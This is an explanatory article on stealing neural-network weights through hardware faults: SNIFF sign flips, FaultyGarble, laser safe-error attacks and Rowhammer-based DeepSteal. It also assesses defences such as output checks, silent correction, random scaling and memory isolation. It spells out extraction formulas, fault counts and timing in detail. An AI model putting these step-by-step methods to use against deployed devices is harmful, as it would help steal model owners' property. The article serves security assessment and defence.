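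It may be possible to defend a model during training. At NeurIPS in December 2025, Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University presented what they call the first defence against this family of attacks, according to a university release by Shipman. The larger label-only attacks came out later, so the defence is worth testing against them.

### How one flipped sign reveals a weight

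Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020), in *SNIFF*, described their attack as the first to use faults to copy a model. The name is short for "sign bit flip fault". Their scenario is a company that takes a public image classifier, keeps all its layers except the last, and trains a new last layer on its own data. It then sells devices that run the result. An attacker buys a few of these devices, feeds them known images and reads the probabilities they display. Since the earlier layers are public, the attacker can calculate every activation that enters the last layer. Only the last layer's weights and biases are secret. (A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum.)

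The attacker runs an image once normally and once with a fault that reverses the sign of one weight, w. Let I be the activation that this weight multiplies. Everything else that contributes to the same class's logit adds up to A, and B is the sum of e raised to the power of each other class's logit. The correct probability of the class is

z = e^(Iw + A) / (e^(Iw + A) + B).

Taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1 gives

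1/z − 1 = B × e^(−A) × e^(−Iw).

The fault replaces w with −w and leaves A and B alone, so the faulted probability z′ satisfies

1/z′ − 1 = B × e^(−A) × e^(Iw).

Dividing the second result by the first cancels A and B and leaves e^(2Iw). Taking the natural logarithm then gives the weight:

w = (1 / (2I)) × ln[(1/z′ − 1) / (1/z − 1)].

The attacker doesn't need to know the other secret weights, because they are inside A and B. The same formula with I = 1 gives a bias.

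Suppose there are two classes, with an activation of 2, a weight of 0.5, a remaining contribution of 0.1 and a logit of 0 for the other class. The correct logit is 1.1, which gives z = 0.750. With the sign reversed, the logit is −0.9, which gives z′ = 0.289. Then 1/z′ − 1 is 2.460 and 1/z − 1 is 0.333. Their ratio is 7.39, whose logarithm is 2, and dividing that by 2 × 2 recovers the weight of 0.5.

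### What SNIFF demonstrated

Breier and colleagues tested the formula on eleven public image classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They gave each a new last layer with ten classes and trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The recovered weights were wrong by at most 10⁻¹³, which is about the limit of the 64-bit arithmetic they used. In their tests, a copy whose weights were correct to only two decimal places was as accurate as the original, but they argue that exact weights matter to someone who studies inputs very close to the border between two classes.

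A layer with n inputs and m classes has mn weights. Recovering them takes mn faults and 2mn runs, one correct and one faulted for each weight. The biases take another m faults and 2m runs. With ten classes, the last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and requires 20,480 weight faults and 40,960 runs. VGG-16 has 25,088 inputs and would require 250,880 weight faults. An attacker could save almost half the runs by reusing one correct output for every weight, if they find an image that makes every activation nonzero.

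All the faults were simulated. The team recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller running a small network and could pick out individual multiplications, which would help an attacker time a fault, but they didn't inject one. A real attack would have to reverse each of 20,480 signs, one at a time, without disturbing anything else. The attack also works only on the last layer, and it fails if the company has retrained the earlier layers too, because the attacker can't then calculate I.

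A more basic objection is that an attacker in this position could copy the classifier without needing any faults. If they know the activations and can see exact probabilities, the correct outputs give simple equations for the weights. In the toy classifier, the logarithm of the ratio of the cat probability to the dog probability equals the difference between the two logits. This difference is 1.5 for activations 2 and 1, and 0.6 for activations 1 and 1. We can call the amounts by which the cat weights exceed the dog weights a and b.

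- 2a + b = 1.5
- a + b = 0.6

The solution is a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, so a copy with these weights for "cat" and zeros for "dog" gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for every input. For the ResNet-50 example, 2,049 suitable images would be enough to solve for all ten classes, compared with more than 20,000 precisely aimed faults.

In this setting the faults add only the split between the classes, such as the fact that 0.9 is the difference between 0.5 and −0.4. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so correct probabilities can't reveal the split. A company might want to keep it secret, but someone cloning the product doesn't need it. An output check that stopped every SNIFF fault would therefore do little to prevent the cloning that Breier and colleagues had in mind.

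### How much each kind of bit flip reveals

The formula also depends on how the device stores its weights. Inverting the sign bit of a floating-point weight turns 0.5 into −0.5, but inverting the top bit of a signed 8-bit integer changes the stored number by 128, whatever its value. In the toy classifier, which has a scale of 0.01 and a first activation of 2, this moves the cat logit by 2.56. An attacker who applied the SNIFF formula would calculate 0.64 for every weight that is zero or positive and −0.64 for every negative one, and so would learn only the sign.

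They can still recover an 8-bit weight by inverting its bits one at a time. Inverting a lower bit raises the weight if the bit was 0 and lowers it if the bit was 1, so the direction in which the logit moves reveals the bit. Recovering each weight this way takes eight faults instead of one, which comes to 163,840 faults for the ResNet-50 layer.

The table lists what one known bit flip reveals to someone who knows the activation and can see exact logits.

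| Bit inverted | Signed 8-bit integer | Floating point |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit | the sign | the whole weight |
| Exponent bit | not applicable | the whole weight, or two candidates for it |
| Lower or fraction bit | that bit | the weight's approximate size, and that bit if the sign is already known |

A flip in a high exponent bit reveals less when the attacker sees probabilities instead of logits. A flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 drives the probability to 100%, and one that turns −0.5 into −32,768 drives it to zero, so the attacker learns only the sign.

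An accidental flip hits a random bit of a random weight. If the fault persists, the attacker can identify the weight by sending several inputs, because the shift in the logit is always proportional to the activation that the faulty weight multiplies. The attacker then learns one of the 163,840 bits in the example's 8-bit last layer. Because accidental errors are so rare, the leak is negligible.

### Rounding or hiding the scores

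In the worked example, the attacker can still estimate the weight if the provider rounds the probabilities. Rounding to two decimals gives 0.75 and 0.29, and the attacker calculates a weight of 0.4985 instead of 0.5. Even rounding to one decimal gives a weight of 0.56.

The attack is easier in that example because the weight and the activation are both large. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, a weight might be 0.02 and its activation 0.4. Reversing the weight's sign shifts the logit by only 0.016. If the probability was 0.500, it falls to 0.496 and still rounds to 0.50, so the attacker calculates a weight of zero. If it was 0.506, it falls to 0.502, the rounded value drops from 0.51 to 0.50, and the attacker calculates a weight of 0.05.

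Neither answer is right, but an attacker can average out the rounding error by repeating the attack with many different images. The probability falls by 0.004, so about 40% of starting points cross a rounding boundary, and the average answer is 40% of 0.05, or 0.02, which is correct. Getting within about 10% of this weight would take around 150 images. If each image requires a new transient fault, the ResNet-50 layer requires about three million faults instead of 20,480, which is a real obstacle. If the fault persists, one fault per weight is still enough, and the attacker only needs more ordinary queries.

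Hiding the scores altogether makes a single faulted output much less informative. If reversing a sign changes the label from "cat" to "dog", the attacker learns that the cat weight was positive, but if the label stays the same, they learn very little. A persistent fault, however, lets them search for ties again. In the toy classifier, with the second activation at 1, the tie lies at 0.333. Reversing the sign of the second cat weight, 0.3, moves the tie to 1. The two ties are 0.667 apart, which is twice the weight divided by 0.9, so the attacker learns the weight relative to the other differences. Locating each tie takes about twenty labels.

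For correct outputs, the benefit of hiding scores is easier to estimate. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier attack recovered LeNet-5's convolutional layers from logits with about 160 million queries, while their own attack from labels took 2.1 billion. Hiding the logits therefore meant that extraction took about thirteen times as many queries. That increase helps protect a service that limits its customers' queries, but not a device that the attacker has at home.

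### Faulting an encrypted inference

Secure two-party inference is meant to let a client use a model without seeing its weights, even if part of the computation runs on the client's device. One way to build it is with a garbled circuit. The model owner replaces the 0 and the 1 on every wire of a digital circuit with two random codes. The client computes with these codes without knowing which stands for 0 and which for 1, and can decode only the final output.

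*FaultyGarble*, a 2024 workshop paper by Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues, attacks this design by faulting the processor's instructions. The client can usefully change the instructions because they aren't encoded and the processor design is public. Changing the data wouldn't help, because the client doesn't know which code stands for 0 and which for 1.

Multiplying two bits is the same as the logical operation AND. When the client sets every input to zero, every activation is also zero, because the attacked networks have no biases. Every product is then zero, so the client learns nothing from the output. But if a fault changes one AND in the last layer into XOR, that operation returns the weight w instead of zero, since 0 XOR w equals w. The client can then read the weight by decoding the output.

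Weights in earlier layers pass through the later layers before reaching the output. The client works backwards from the last layer, so they already know the later weights and can divide them out. ReLU would still replace a negative value with zero, so a second kind of fault changes an instruction inside ReLU to make it pass every value on unchanged.

The table compares the resources required with those for a 2020 attack that extracts an unprotected model from correct outputs. The first column gives the number of inputs, followed by the number of neurons in each layer.

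| Network | Weights | Queries with faults | Faults | Queries without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 100,480 | 200,832 | about 3 million |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 25,120 | 50,208 | about 600,000 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 210 | 610 | about 66,000 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 620 | 1,820 | about 140,000 |

The published fault counts for deeper networks may be unreliable. Hashemi and colleagues claim that the number of faults needed doesn't depend on depth, but in their own formula it grows with the square of the number of layers. For the last two networks in the table, the formula gives 1,210 and 3,620 faults, about twice the published figures.

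Hashemi and colleagues simulated most of the attack, using a network with two hidden layers of five neurons. They then used a laser on an FPGA to change an AND instruction into an XOR in the last layer, and confirmed that the processor returned the expected faulty value and executed the next instruction correctly. They didn't repeat this for earlier layers, where the attack needs several such faults in the same run and the ReLU fault has to change more than one bit of an instruction.

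Faults cut the number of queries by a factor of 24 to about 300. But clients can in principle still extract the weights from correct outputs if those outputs are precise enough, because encryption doesn't hide the final output from them. A client who can query freely might well prefer three million ordinary queries to 200,000 precisely timed laser shots. Faults would be more attractive where the owner charges for each query or limits their number.

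An output check is difficult to add here because the client decodes the result, so the owner cannot withhold it. Protocols of this type have a safeguard called cut-and-choose, which protects the client against a cheating owner. The owner sends many garbled circuits, and the client opens some to check that they were built correctly, then runs the rest and takes the majority result. A client who is the attacker can still follow every step, cause a fault in just one of the circuits and look at its output before taking the majority.

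Hashemi and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to garble the program as well as the data, so that the attacker can't tell which operation to fault. The other is to tie each code to all the computations before it, so that a fault makes all the later codes invalid and leaves the client with nothing to decode. This acts as an output check that the client can't bypass, but it requires much more computation and communication.

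### Testing whether a check stops the leak

Withholding corrupted outputs blocks the SNIFF attack, because its formula requires z′. This works only if the check catches the fault and the attacker can't see the output before it is checked. A cloud service can easily meet the second condition. It is much harder to meet on a device the attacker holds, because they may be able to read the result from a wire or use a second fault to skip the comparison.

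An assessor can test the first condition by simulating faults in software. They pick a few thousand weights in the last layer, large and small, and reverse the sign of one at a time, or invert single bits if the weights are integers. For each change, they run the full serving system on inputs that strongly activate that weight and record exactly what a customer would receive. Whenever a corrupted output gets through, they use the formula to estimate the weight and compare the estimate with the true value.

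Including small weights is important. The check may not distinguish a sign flip that moves a logit by 0.016 from normal variation, but a customer who sees exact scores can still calculate the weight from that change. Range checks may miss even large flips, since −0.5 is as plausible a weight as 0.5.

The assessor should run each test twice, once with the fault in a single computation and once with it in the stored weights. Breier and colleagues list repeated execution as a countermeasure, but note that it fails if the attacker hits the same instruction in every run. It also fails if the fault persists in the stored weights.

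The number of trials limits how much a clean result proves. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen faults produces a released corrupted output, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand. In a layer with 20,480 weights, up to about 20 could still leak.

Finally, the assessor should build a copy of the model from correct outputs alone, using as many queries as a customer could realistically make. The assessor should then measure the copy's fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which it gives the same prediction as the original. If this copy is as good as one built with the help of faults, the check isn't protecting the model from being copied, and the owner would do better to limit queries or show less detailed scores.

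## Learning weights from whether an error occurred

SNIFF works only if the attacker can read a wrong output. A safe-error attack only requires the attacker to notice whether the output changed. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) brought this method from cryptography to neural networks in *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*.

The target is a network on a microcontroller, a small chip used in household devices and sensors. The network stores its weights, activations and output scores as 8-bit integers. The attacker has physical access to the device, knows the architecture and can run unlimited inputs, but doesn't know the weights and has less than 10% of the training data. After practising on an identical device, the attacker can also force a chosen bit of a weight to 1 as the chip reads it.

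### What a changed or unchanged score means

The attacker runs the same input twice, once normally and once with a bit-set fault, which forces one bit of one weight to 1. If the scores differ, the fault must have changed the bit, so it was 0. If the scores are the same, the bit may already have been 1, or it may have been 0 and the change did not carry through to the output.

| Stored bit | Bit after the fault | Scores | What the attacker concludes |
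|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | changed | the bit was 0 |
| 0 | 1 | unchanged | doubtful |
| 1 | 1 | unchanged | doubtful |

Changes get lost mainly through rounding. This kind of device gives its scores as whole numbers from 0 to 127, so the toy classifier's 82% for "cat" and 18% for "dog" become 104 and 23. Setting the last bit of the first cat weight to 1 changes the weight from 50 to 51. The probability of "cat" rises from 81.8% to 82.1%, but the score is still 104, so the attacker can't tell that the bit was 0.

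Many simulations round only the stored weights and do the rest of the arithmetic at full precision. Hector and colleagues found that their attack easily recovers most bits under these conditions. These simulations therefore exaggerate how much would leak from a device that rounds everything. The figures below come from the harder setting, where everything is rounded.

*Laser Fault Injection Against Embedded Neural Network Model* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this fault on a microcontroller. The researchers aimed a laser at a weight of 32 (00100000) while the chip was loading it, targeting one bit at a time from left to right. Each shot forced its target bit to 1, so the chip read the weight as −96, 96, 32, 48, 40, 36, 34 and 33. Only the third shot left the weight at 32, because that bit was already 1. The researchers could read the resulting weight directly, whereas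 an attacker has to infer it from the scores.

### Inferring the ones

A changed score can only prove that a bit was 0. Hector and colleagues use the size of the changes to find the bits that were 1. Their example is the weight 125, or 01111101 in binary.

| Bit set to 1 | Weight becomes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| first | −3 | −128 |
| second to sixth, one at a time | 125 | none |
| seventh | 127 | +2 |
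| eighth | 125 | none |

Suppose both real changes show up in the scores, so the attacker knows that the first and seventh bits are 0. A change of only 2 in the weight was enough to alter the scores. If any of the second to sixth bits had been 0, setting it would have changed the weight by at least 4, which the attacker should also have seen. The attacker therefore concludes that all five bits are 1.

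The attacker now knows seven of the eight bits, two from changed scores and five by inference. (The count in the paper's text is six.) The weight must be 124 or 125. The last bit is still unknown because there is no lower bit to compare it with.

With 5,000 specially made inputs, this rule raised the share of bits recovered from a small convolutional network from 47.05% to 80.1%. It is also the only way the attack can identify a negative weight, because the top bit of a negative weight is already 1 and never reacts to a bit-set fault. In a weight of −1 (11111111), no bit reacts to such a fault, so the attacker has no error from which to infer the weight.

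The rule can give the wrong sign for a weight when a neuron's sum is slightly negative and ReLU therefore outputs zero. Raising one of the neuron's positive weights by 2 may push the sum above zero and change the scores, while setting the top bit of the same weight lowers it by 128 and leaves the output at zero. The attacker would then infer that the weight is negative, unless another input made the neuron active and revealed the mistake. In the simulations, fewer than 1% of the inferred bits were wrong after 150 inputs for the convolutional network and 300 for a fully connected one.

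Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, dealt with doubtful bits more crudely. They assumed that a top bit was 1 if none of 500 random images produced a change. In a simulation with 109,000 weights, this recovered 91.9% of the top bits. Every error under that assumption is a 0 mistaken for a 1, so if half the weights were zero or positive, the attacker would have got the sign of about one in six of those wrong.

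Ren (2024), in *Exploring fault injection attacks against embedded neural networks*, simulated the opposite fault, which forces bits to 0, and counted doubtful bits as 0. Ren's attacker observes accuracy on a test set instead of the scores. Accuracy is a weaker signal because a fault can change many scores while leaving the number of correct answers the same.

### Inputs that the model finds hard

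How much an input reveals depends heavily on how certain the model's prediction is. Hector and colleagues call a prediction certain if one class has the full score of 127, and uncertain if at least two classes have a score above zero. They compared inputs that produce each kind of prediction on a small fully connected network for handwritten digits and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs.

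| | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Average bits recovered from a certain input | 131 | 1,656 |
| Average bits recovered from an uncertain input | 8,438 | 55,388 |
| Certain inputs that revealed nothing | 47.65% | 14.23% |
| Uncertain inputs that revealed nothing | 0% | 0% |

For example, in the toy classifier, activations of 2 and 1 give a cat score of 104. Setting the second bit of the weight 50 turns it into 114 and raises the score to 120, so the attacker sees the change. With activations of 20 and 10, the scores are already 127 and 0. The same fault would push the cat score higher, but scores can't go above 127, so the output stays the same.

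The model often misclassifies inputs close to a tie. The convolutional network was correct on 92% of test images when its prediction was certain, but on only 57% when it was uncertain. The attack doesn't depend on the prediction being correct, so the attacker doesn't need realistic images. Random noise was enough for the fully connected network, which gave uncertain predictions for 90% of random inputs, but the convolutional network gave nearly all random inputs the same label with full confidence.

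Hector and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find suitable inputs for that network. It starts with 150 random images and a target set of scores spread over several classes. In each round, it keeps mostly the images whose scores are closest to the target, swaps halves between pairs of images, and adds noise to some of them. For this search, the attacker needs only the scores that the device normally returns and doesn't have to cause any faults.

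With 150 such inputs, the simulated attack recovered 80% of the convolutional network's most significant bits, and with 1,500 it recovered about 90%. Further inputs added little, because they mostly revealed the same bits again. Limiting the number of ordinary queries would therefore be less effective against this attack than against the label-only attacks, which needed billions of queries. But the attacker has to repeat each input for every bit they want to test, with a new fault each time.

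### Training a copy from partial weights

Knowing most of the bits is not enough to run the model accurately. Hector and colleagues knew at least 90% of the most significant bits in the convolutional network, but when they filled the gaps with random bits, it classified only 26% of images correctly. They therefore used the known bits as limits while training a substitute model, a method they took from DeepSteal, a 2022 Rowhammer attack.

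Each partly known weight has a range of possible values. If the attacker knows that the first two bits of the toy weight 50 are both 0, the weight must lie between 0 and 63, and the middle of that range is 31.5. If they know that the weight −40 begins with 110, it must lie between −64 and −33, and the middle is −48.5.

Training then minimises

classification error + λ × (distance of the weights from their middle values).

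The first term makes the copy learn from the attacker's images. The second pulls each partly known weight towards the middle of its range, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The training program updates the middle values during training, and after each pass through the data it moves any weight outside its range back inside. Fully known weights stay fixed, and completely unknown ones train without the second term.

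The attacker had 8% of the training data. The table gives the accuracy and fidelity of the copies.

| Most significant bits recovered (at least) | Convolutional: accuracy | Convolutional: fidelity | Fully connected: accuracy | Fully connected: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.27% | 85.58% | 92.93% | 96.44% |
| 80% | 69.36% | 77.00% | 92.09% | 95.48% |
| 70% | 54.59% | 61.10% | 90.52% | 93.66% |
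| 60% | 40.55% | 44.66% | 64.50% | 66.56% |
| Original model | 79.4% | 100% | 94.94% | 100% |

The best convolutional copy is useful to a thief in itself, although it disagrees with the original on about one image in seven. It also works well for planning other attacks. When the team made small changes to images to fool the copy, the original's accuracy on those images fell to 1.83%. Using the original's own weights to choose the changes was only slightly more effective, lowering accuracy to 0.42%.

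It is unclear how much the faults contributed to the fully connected network's 92.93%, because the comparison has no copy trained on the same 8% of the data without any recovered bits. A small network trained from scratch on a few thousand handwritten digits can usually classify more than 90% correctly. The convolutional results are stronger evidence for the attack, since the copies improved by almost 35 points as the share of known top bits rose from 60% to 90%.

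### The trial on a real microcontroller

Apart from the laser shots at single weights, all the results so far in this attack come from software. Hector and colleagues also ran a first trial on an ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller, using the laser and network from Dumont and colleagues' 2023 paper. The network had only 620 weights and biases and classified digits compressed to 50 numbers each. With 15 crafted inputs, Hector's team recovered 90% of the most significant bits.

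The attack needs one inference and one fault for every combination of bit and input. At 0.15 seconds per inference, the total was

4,960 bits × 15 inputs × 0.15 seconds = 11,160 seconds,

or about three hours. Attacking only the most significant bits would take about 23 minutes.

The team had full access to the model and its program (white-box conditions). They added a signal to the program that triggered the laser when the chip was loading the target weight, and they compiled the code without optimisation. An attacker without this access would have to work out the timing from outside, for instance from the chip's power consumption, which the paper leaves to future research. The trial shows that the faults can be precise and repeatable enough for this attack on a tiny network, but not that someone could steal an unknown model from a sealed product.

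Dumont and colleagues noted that a single shot from their laser can also affect two neighbouring bits. In a safe-error attack, a changed score would then mean only that at least one of the two bits was 0. A shot that misses altogether is less of a problem for the attacker, because it looks like a doubtful result and the attacker can try the bit again with another input.

Time becomes a serious obstacle as networks grow. Testing the top bits of the simulated 109,000-weight network with 500 images would take about 95 days at 0.15 seconds per run, and each run would probably take longer on a network of that size. An attacker could perhaps halve the time by moving to the next bit as soon as one causes a change. Even so, the time required rules out casual theft, though the attack might still be worthwhile for a valuable model in a device the attacker owns.

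No other team seems to have published a replication of the laser trial. Hector and colleagues suggested trying electromagnetic pulses, which had already forced bits to 0 in larger processors. The pulses that Breier and colleagues used in 2026 were far too imprecise for this. Hashemi and colleagues used a laser in *FaultyGarble* (2024), but they read the weights from the content of the faulty output. *BarkBeetle* (2025) uses faults to steal decision trees rather than neural networks.

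Synchronising a laser with a running program may be becoming less of an obstacle, because researchers have since used one to cause faults in the Flash memory of a microcontroller that was switched off.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose the manufacturer now adds an output check that runs every inference twice and returns no answer if the scores differ. The laser alters a weight only as the chip reads it and leaves the stored value intact, so a fault in one run doesn't affect the other. The check should catch every fault that changes the scores.

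| Stored bit | Effect of the fault | No check | Check with a visible refusal | Check with silent correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | scores change | attacker sees changed scores | attacker sees a refusal | attacker sees the usual scores |
| 0 | change gets lost | usual scores | usual scores | usual scores |
| 1 | none | usual scores | usual scores | usual scores |

A refusal appears exactly when the attacker would otherwise have seen changed scores, so it reveals the same bit. The attacker can still use the rule for inferring the ones and train the copy. This is an inference from the truth table. Yen and Joye made the same point about cryptographic devices in 2000. Hector and colleagues mention redundancy and integrity checks as standard protections that can add too much overhead for a whole model, but they tested only a different defence.

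If the device shows users only a label, a visible refusal can leak information that the label would not. The fault that raises the cat score from 104 to 120 leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker can learn that the bit was 0 only from the refusal.

A more sensitive check can reveal more to an attacker. The fault that turns 50 into 51 doesn't alter the rounded scores, but it moves the cat logit from 1.30 to 1.32. A check that compares logits would refuse the result, which would tell the attacker that the fault had changed the value. A check that verifies each weight as the chip loads it would react to every fault that changes a weight, whatever the input. The attacker could then read all 4,960 bits of the small network with one fault each, instead of the 74,400 faults in the laser trial, and without crafted inputs or the inference rule.

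Silent correction avoids this. When the two runs disagree, the device finds the right result, for example by running the inference a third time, and returns it without reporting the error. Every row of the table then ends with the usual scores, and the attacker learns nothing from them. This works only if the attacker can't cause the same fault in the repeated runs and can't notice the repetition. On the microcontroller in the trial, one extra inference would delay the answer by 0.15 seconds, which is easy to measure. The device must also hide this delay, or the attacker can use it, like a refusal, to tell that an error occurred.

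### Random scaling as a defence

Hector and colleagues propose making the scores vary slightly from run to run, so that a change in them no longer proves that an error occurred. They tested this on their network's last convolutional layer. For each inference, the program draws eight random factors between 0.9 and 1 and multiplies the layer's outputs by them, with each factor covering eight channels. Accuracy fell only from 79.40% to 79.30%, and the basic attack stopped working because two runs on the same input were unlikely to give equal scores.

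An attacker can get around this by averaging scores over repeated runs. The team ran each of 5,000 crafted inputs in two sets of many fault-free runs, then compared the average scores from the two sets.

| Runs in each average | Average difference per score, on the scale of 0 to 127 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 |

They conclude that an attacker would need at least 1,000 inferences for each input, with one fault per inference. Causing that many faults would be very difficult with many methods. If the small network in the laser trial behaved the same way, attacking just its most significant bits would take about 16 days instead of 23 minutes.

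Some bits would probably need fewer than 1,000 runs and others more. A fault that moves a score by 16 points, like the one in the toy classifier, should be detectable after about ten runs, which would cut the 16 days to four hours. A fault that moves a score by a single point might be hard to confirm even after 1,000 runs. Faults in the top bits usually cause the largest shifts, so random scaling protects those bits least, and the attack depends on them most. A persistent fault would again let the attacker do all the averaging with ordinary queries.

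Confident predictions may be another weakness. If the model is very sure of an answer, scaling one layer by up to 10% may leave the scores at 127 and zero every time. An attacker could find such inputs with ordinary queries, then treat any change in the scores as a sign that the fault had an effect. These inputs leak less, but they still leaked 1,656 bits each on average in the unprotected convolutional network. The published test of the defence used inputs designed to produce uncertain predictions, so it provides little evidence about this variant of the attack. Simulating the variant would take little computation.

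Random scaling also works poorly with an output check. If the two runs draw different random factors, their scores will differ even without a fault, so the check has to accept differences of several points. If both runs use the same factors, the check can be exact, but an attacker who sees a refusal then knows that a fault changed the scores. Random variation no longer hides the change, so a single refusal could replace the 1,000 runs. A manufacturer who wants both protections would therefore have to correct errors silently.

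CEA's *Congratulations to Kevin Hector for his Best Paper award* (2024), a news item from the French research institute where much of this work took place, described countermeasures as a current research topic. Random scaling makes the attack considerably harder while reducing accuracy very little, so it is worth using on a device that people can open. An owner shouldn't rely on it alone until someone has tested it against attackers who choose stable inputs or average only as long as each bit requires.

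## Learning weights from faults in neighbouring memory

A safe-error attack has to disturb the victim's weight. With Rowhammer, an attacker can instead try to cause a fault in their own memory and infer the weight from whether the fault occurs.

### Three cells in a column

Only a small share of memory cells are weak enough for hammering to flip them. Whether a weak cell flips also depends on the bits directly above and below it. A cell that can change from 0 to 1 usually does so when both of these neighbours hold 1, and usually stays at 0 otherwise.

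The table shows a column of three cells. The top one holds the most significant bit of a weight from the toy classifier. The attacker controls the other two and already knows that the middle cell can flip from 0 to 1.

| | Weight stored as 50 (00110010) | Weight stored as −40 (11011000) |
|---|---|---|
| Cell above (victim's) | 0 | 1 |
| Middle cell (attacker's, vulnerable) | 0 | 0 |
| Cell below (attacker's) | 1 | 1 |
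| Middle cell after hammering | 0 | 1 |
| What the attacker concludes | weight is zero or positive | weight is negative |

The attacker hammers the outer rows by reading their own data in those rows, so they never access the weight. If the middle cell can flip only from 1 to 0, the attacker reverses the two bits they control, and a flip then means the weight's bit is 0. A flip and the absence of a flip are both informative because the attacker has already tested the middle cell, whereas with bit-set faults an unchanged score left the attacker in doubt.

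*RAMBleed* (Kwong, Genkin and colleagues) introduced this kind of attack in June 2019, using flips in the attacker's own memory to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key (bit-tech, 2019). Until then, security researchers had widely assumed that such flips were harmless. The method needed a copy of the secret on both sides of the vulnerable cell, which is possible with a program such as OpenSSH that can hold several copies of its key. PyTorch and similar programs keep only one copy of a network's weights, so *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) replaced the second copy with one of the attacker's own bits, as shown in the table.

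### What DeepSteal recovered

DeepSteal assumes an attacker who runs an ordinary program on the same machine as an inference service. The attacker knows the model's architecture and has up to 10% of the training data, but sees none of the model's outputs. The tests ran 8-bit image classifiers on the CPU of a desktop computer with 8 GB of DDR3 memory.

Only 0.017% of the machine's memory cells were vulnerable. The attacker can read a bit only when it lies next to one of these cells, so the attack forces the operating system to move the weights to new places in memory between rounds of hammering. Each round needs about one inference by the victim.

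After about 4,000 rounds, the team had recovered roughly 90% of the most significant bits of ResNet-18, a classifier with 11 million weights. They report that this took 10.4 days, but their average times for the individual steps add up to about 273 seconds per round, or 12.6 days in total. The attack therefore probably takes between ten and thirteen days.

Rakin and colleagues then trained substitute models on the leaked bits and 4,096 labelled images from CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 when the attacker uses only the most significant bits. The last column gives the original model's accuracy on images that the team altered to fool the substitute.

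| Rounds of hammering | Days | Copy's accuracy | Copy's fidelity | Original's accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.68% | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| 1,500 | 3.9 | 77.00% | 78.24% | 54.80% |
| 3,000 | 7.8 | 85.39% | 86.97% | 12.49% |
| 4,000 | 10.4 | 88.65% | 90.60% | 2.21% |
| Original model | – | 93.16% | 100% | 0% |

The copy in the first row was trained on the same images without any leaked bits, so the leak accounts for about 16 points of accuracy and 17 points of fidelity. Most of that gain came late, as almost four days of hammering made the copy only about four points more accurate than one trained without the leak. Also collecting the lower bits took 17.3 days and raised the final accuracy only to 89.15%. Another comparison in the paper lists 90.02% accuracy and 91.67% fidelity for ResNet-18 but doesn't give the number of rounds.

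How much the leak helps an attacker also depends on the task. For German traffic signs, a copy trained without leaked bits was already 98.67% accurate, compared with 99.05% for the original model, so an attacker who only wanted a working classifier had little reason to steal bits. For photographs in 100 classes, the leaked bits raised the copy's accuracy from 32.81% to 59.8%, still about ten points below the original.

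The reported times apply only to ResNet-18. The team also built copies of VGG-11, which has twelve times as many weights, but they used the ResNet-18 measurements for the share of bits recovered after each number of rounds. Recovering the same share of a much larger model's bits would presumably take longer. The ResNet-18 attack recovered about 11 top bits a second. At that rate, reading the top bits of a language model with seven billion weights would take about twenty years, although memory with more vulnerable cells would shorten this.

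### Why an output check can't detect it

While the attacker hammers, the weights keep their correct values and every inference gives the correct answer, so running each inference twice would just produce two correct results. Setting a stricter tolerance or hiding the scores wouldn't help either, because the attacker doesn't use the outputs. A query limit is unlikely to help, since 4,000 inferences over ten days is light use and other customers' queries may supply them.

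Hammering can also flip bits in rows that the attacker isn't trying to read. If one of these flips damaged the model, an output check might catch the damage. But the attack doesn't depend on such flips, so an operator can't rely on them as a warning.

### Defences that act on the memory

The surest defence is to keep untrusted programs off the memory chips that hold the weights. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* that Rowhammer works only if the attacker and the victim share a chip. Renting a whole machine provides this separation only if no untrusted code, including scripts in a web browser, runs on it.

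If tenants have to share a machine, the operating system can keep their data in separate regions of memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) names two systems that do this, Siloz and Citadel. Both are for ordinary processors and would need support in NVIDIA's driver to work on a GPU. The separation also has to follow the chip's physical layout. In the *GPUThor* experiments, Lin and colleagues found flips in rows numbered up to 15 away from the hammered row, because neighbouring rows on the chip don't always have consecutive numbers. Leaving one or two numbered rows empty between tenants may therefore not separate them.

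With memory encryption, the bit flips still happen, but they reveal only bits of encrypted weights, which are useless to the attacker. Rakin and colleagues suggested hardware enclaves such as Intel's SGX, which decrypt data only inside the processor. They noted in 2021 that enclaves made programs several times slower and could hold only 96 MB of encrypted data, too little for a large network.

They also suggested that the inference program could decrypt weights just before using them. At their figure of eight processor cycles per 16 weights, this would add about two milliseconds to a ResNet-18 inference on one core, and more than a second to each word fragment generated by a model with seven billion weights.

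GPUs have a protected mode called confidential computing, but Lin and colleagues list its effect on their GPUBreach attack as unknown. Before relying on this mode, an assessor should find out whether it encrypts the GPU's own memory or only the data travelling to and from the GPU.

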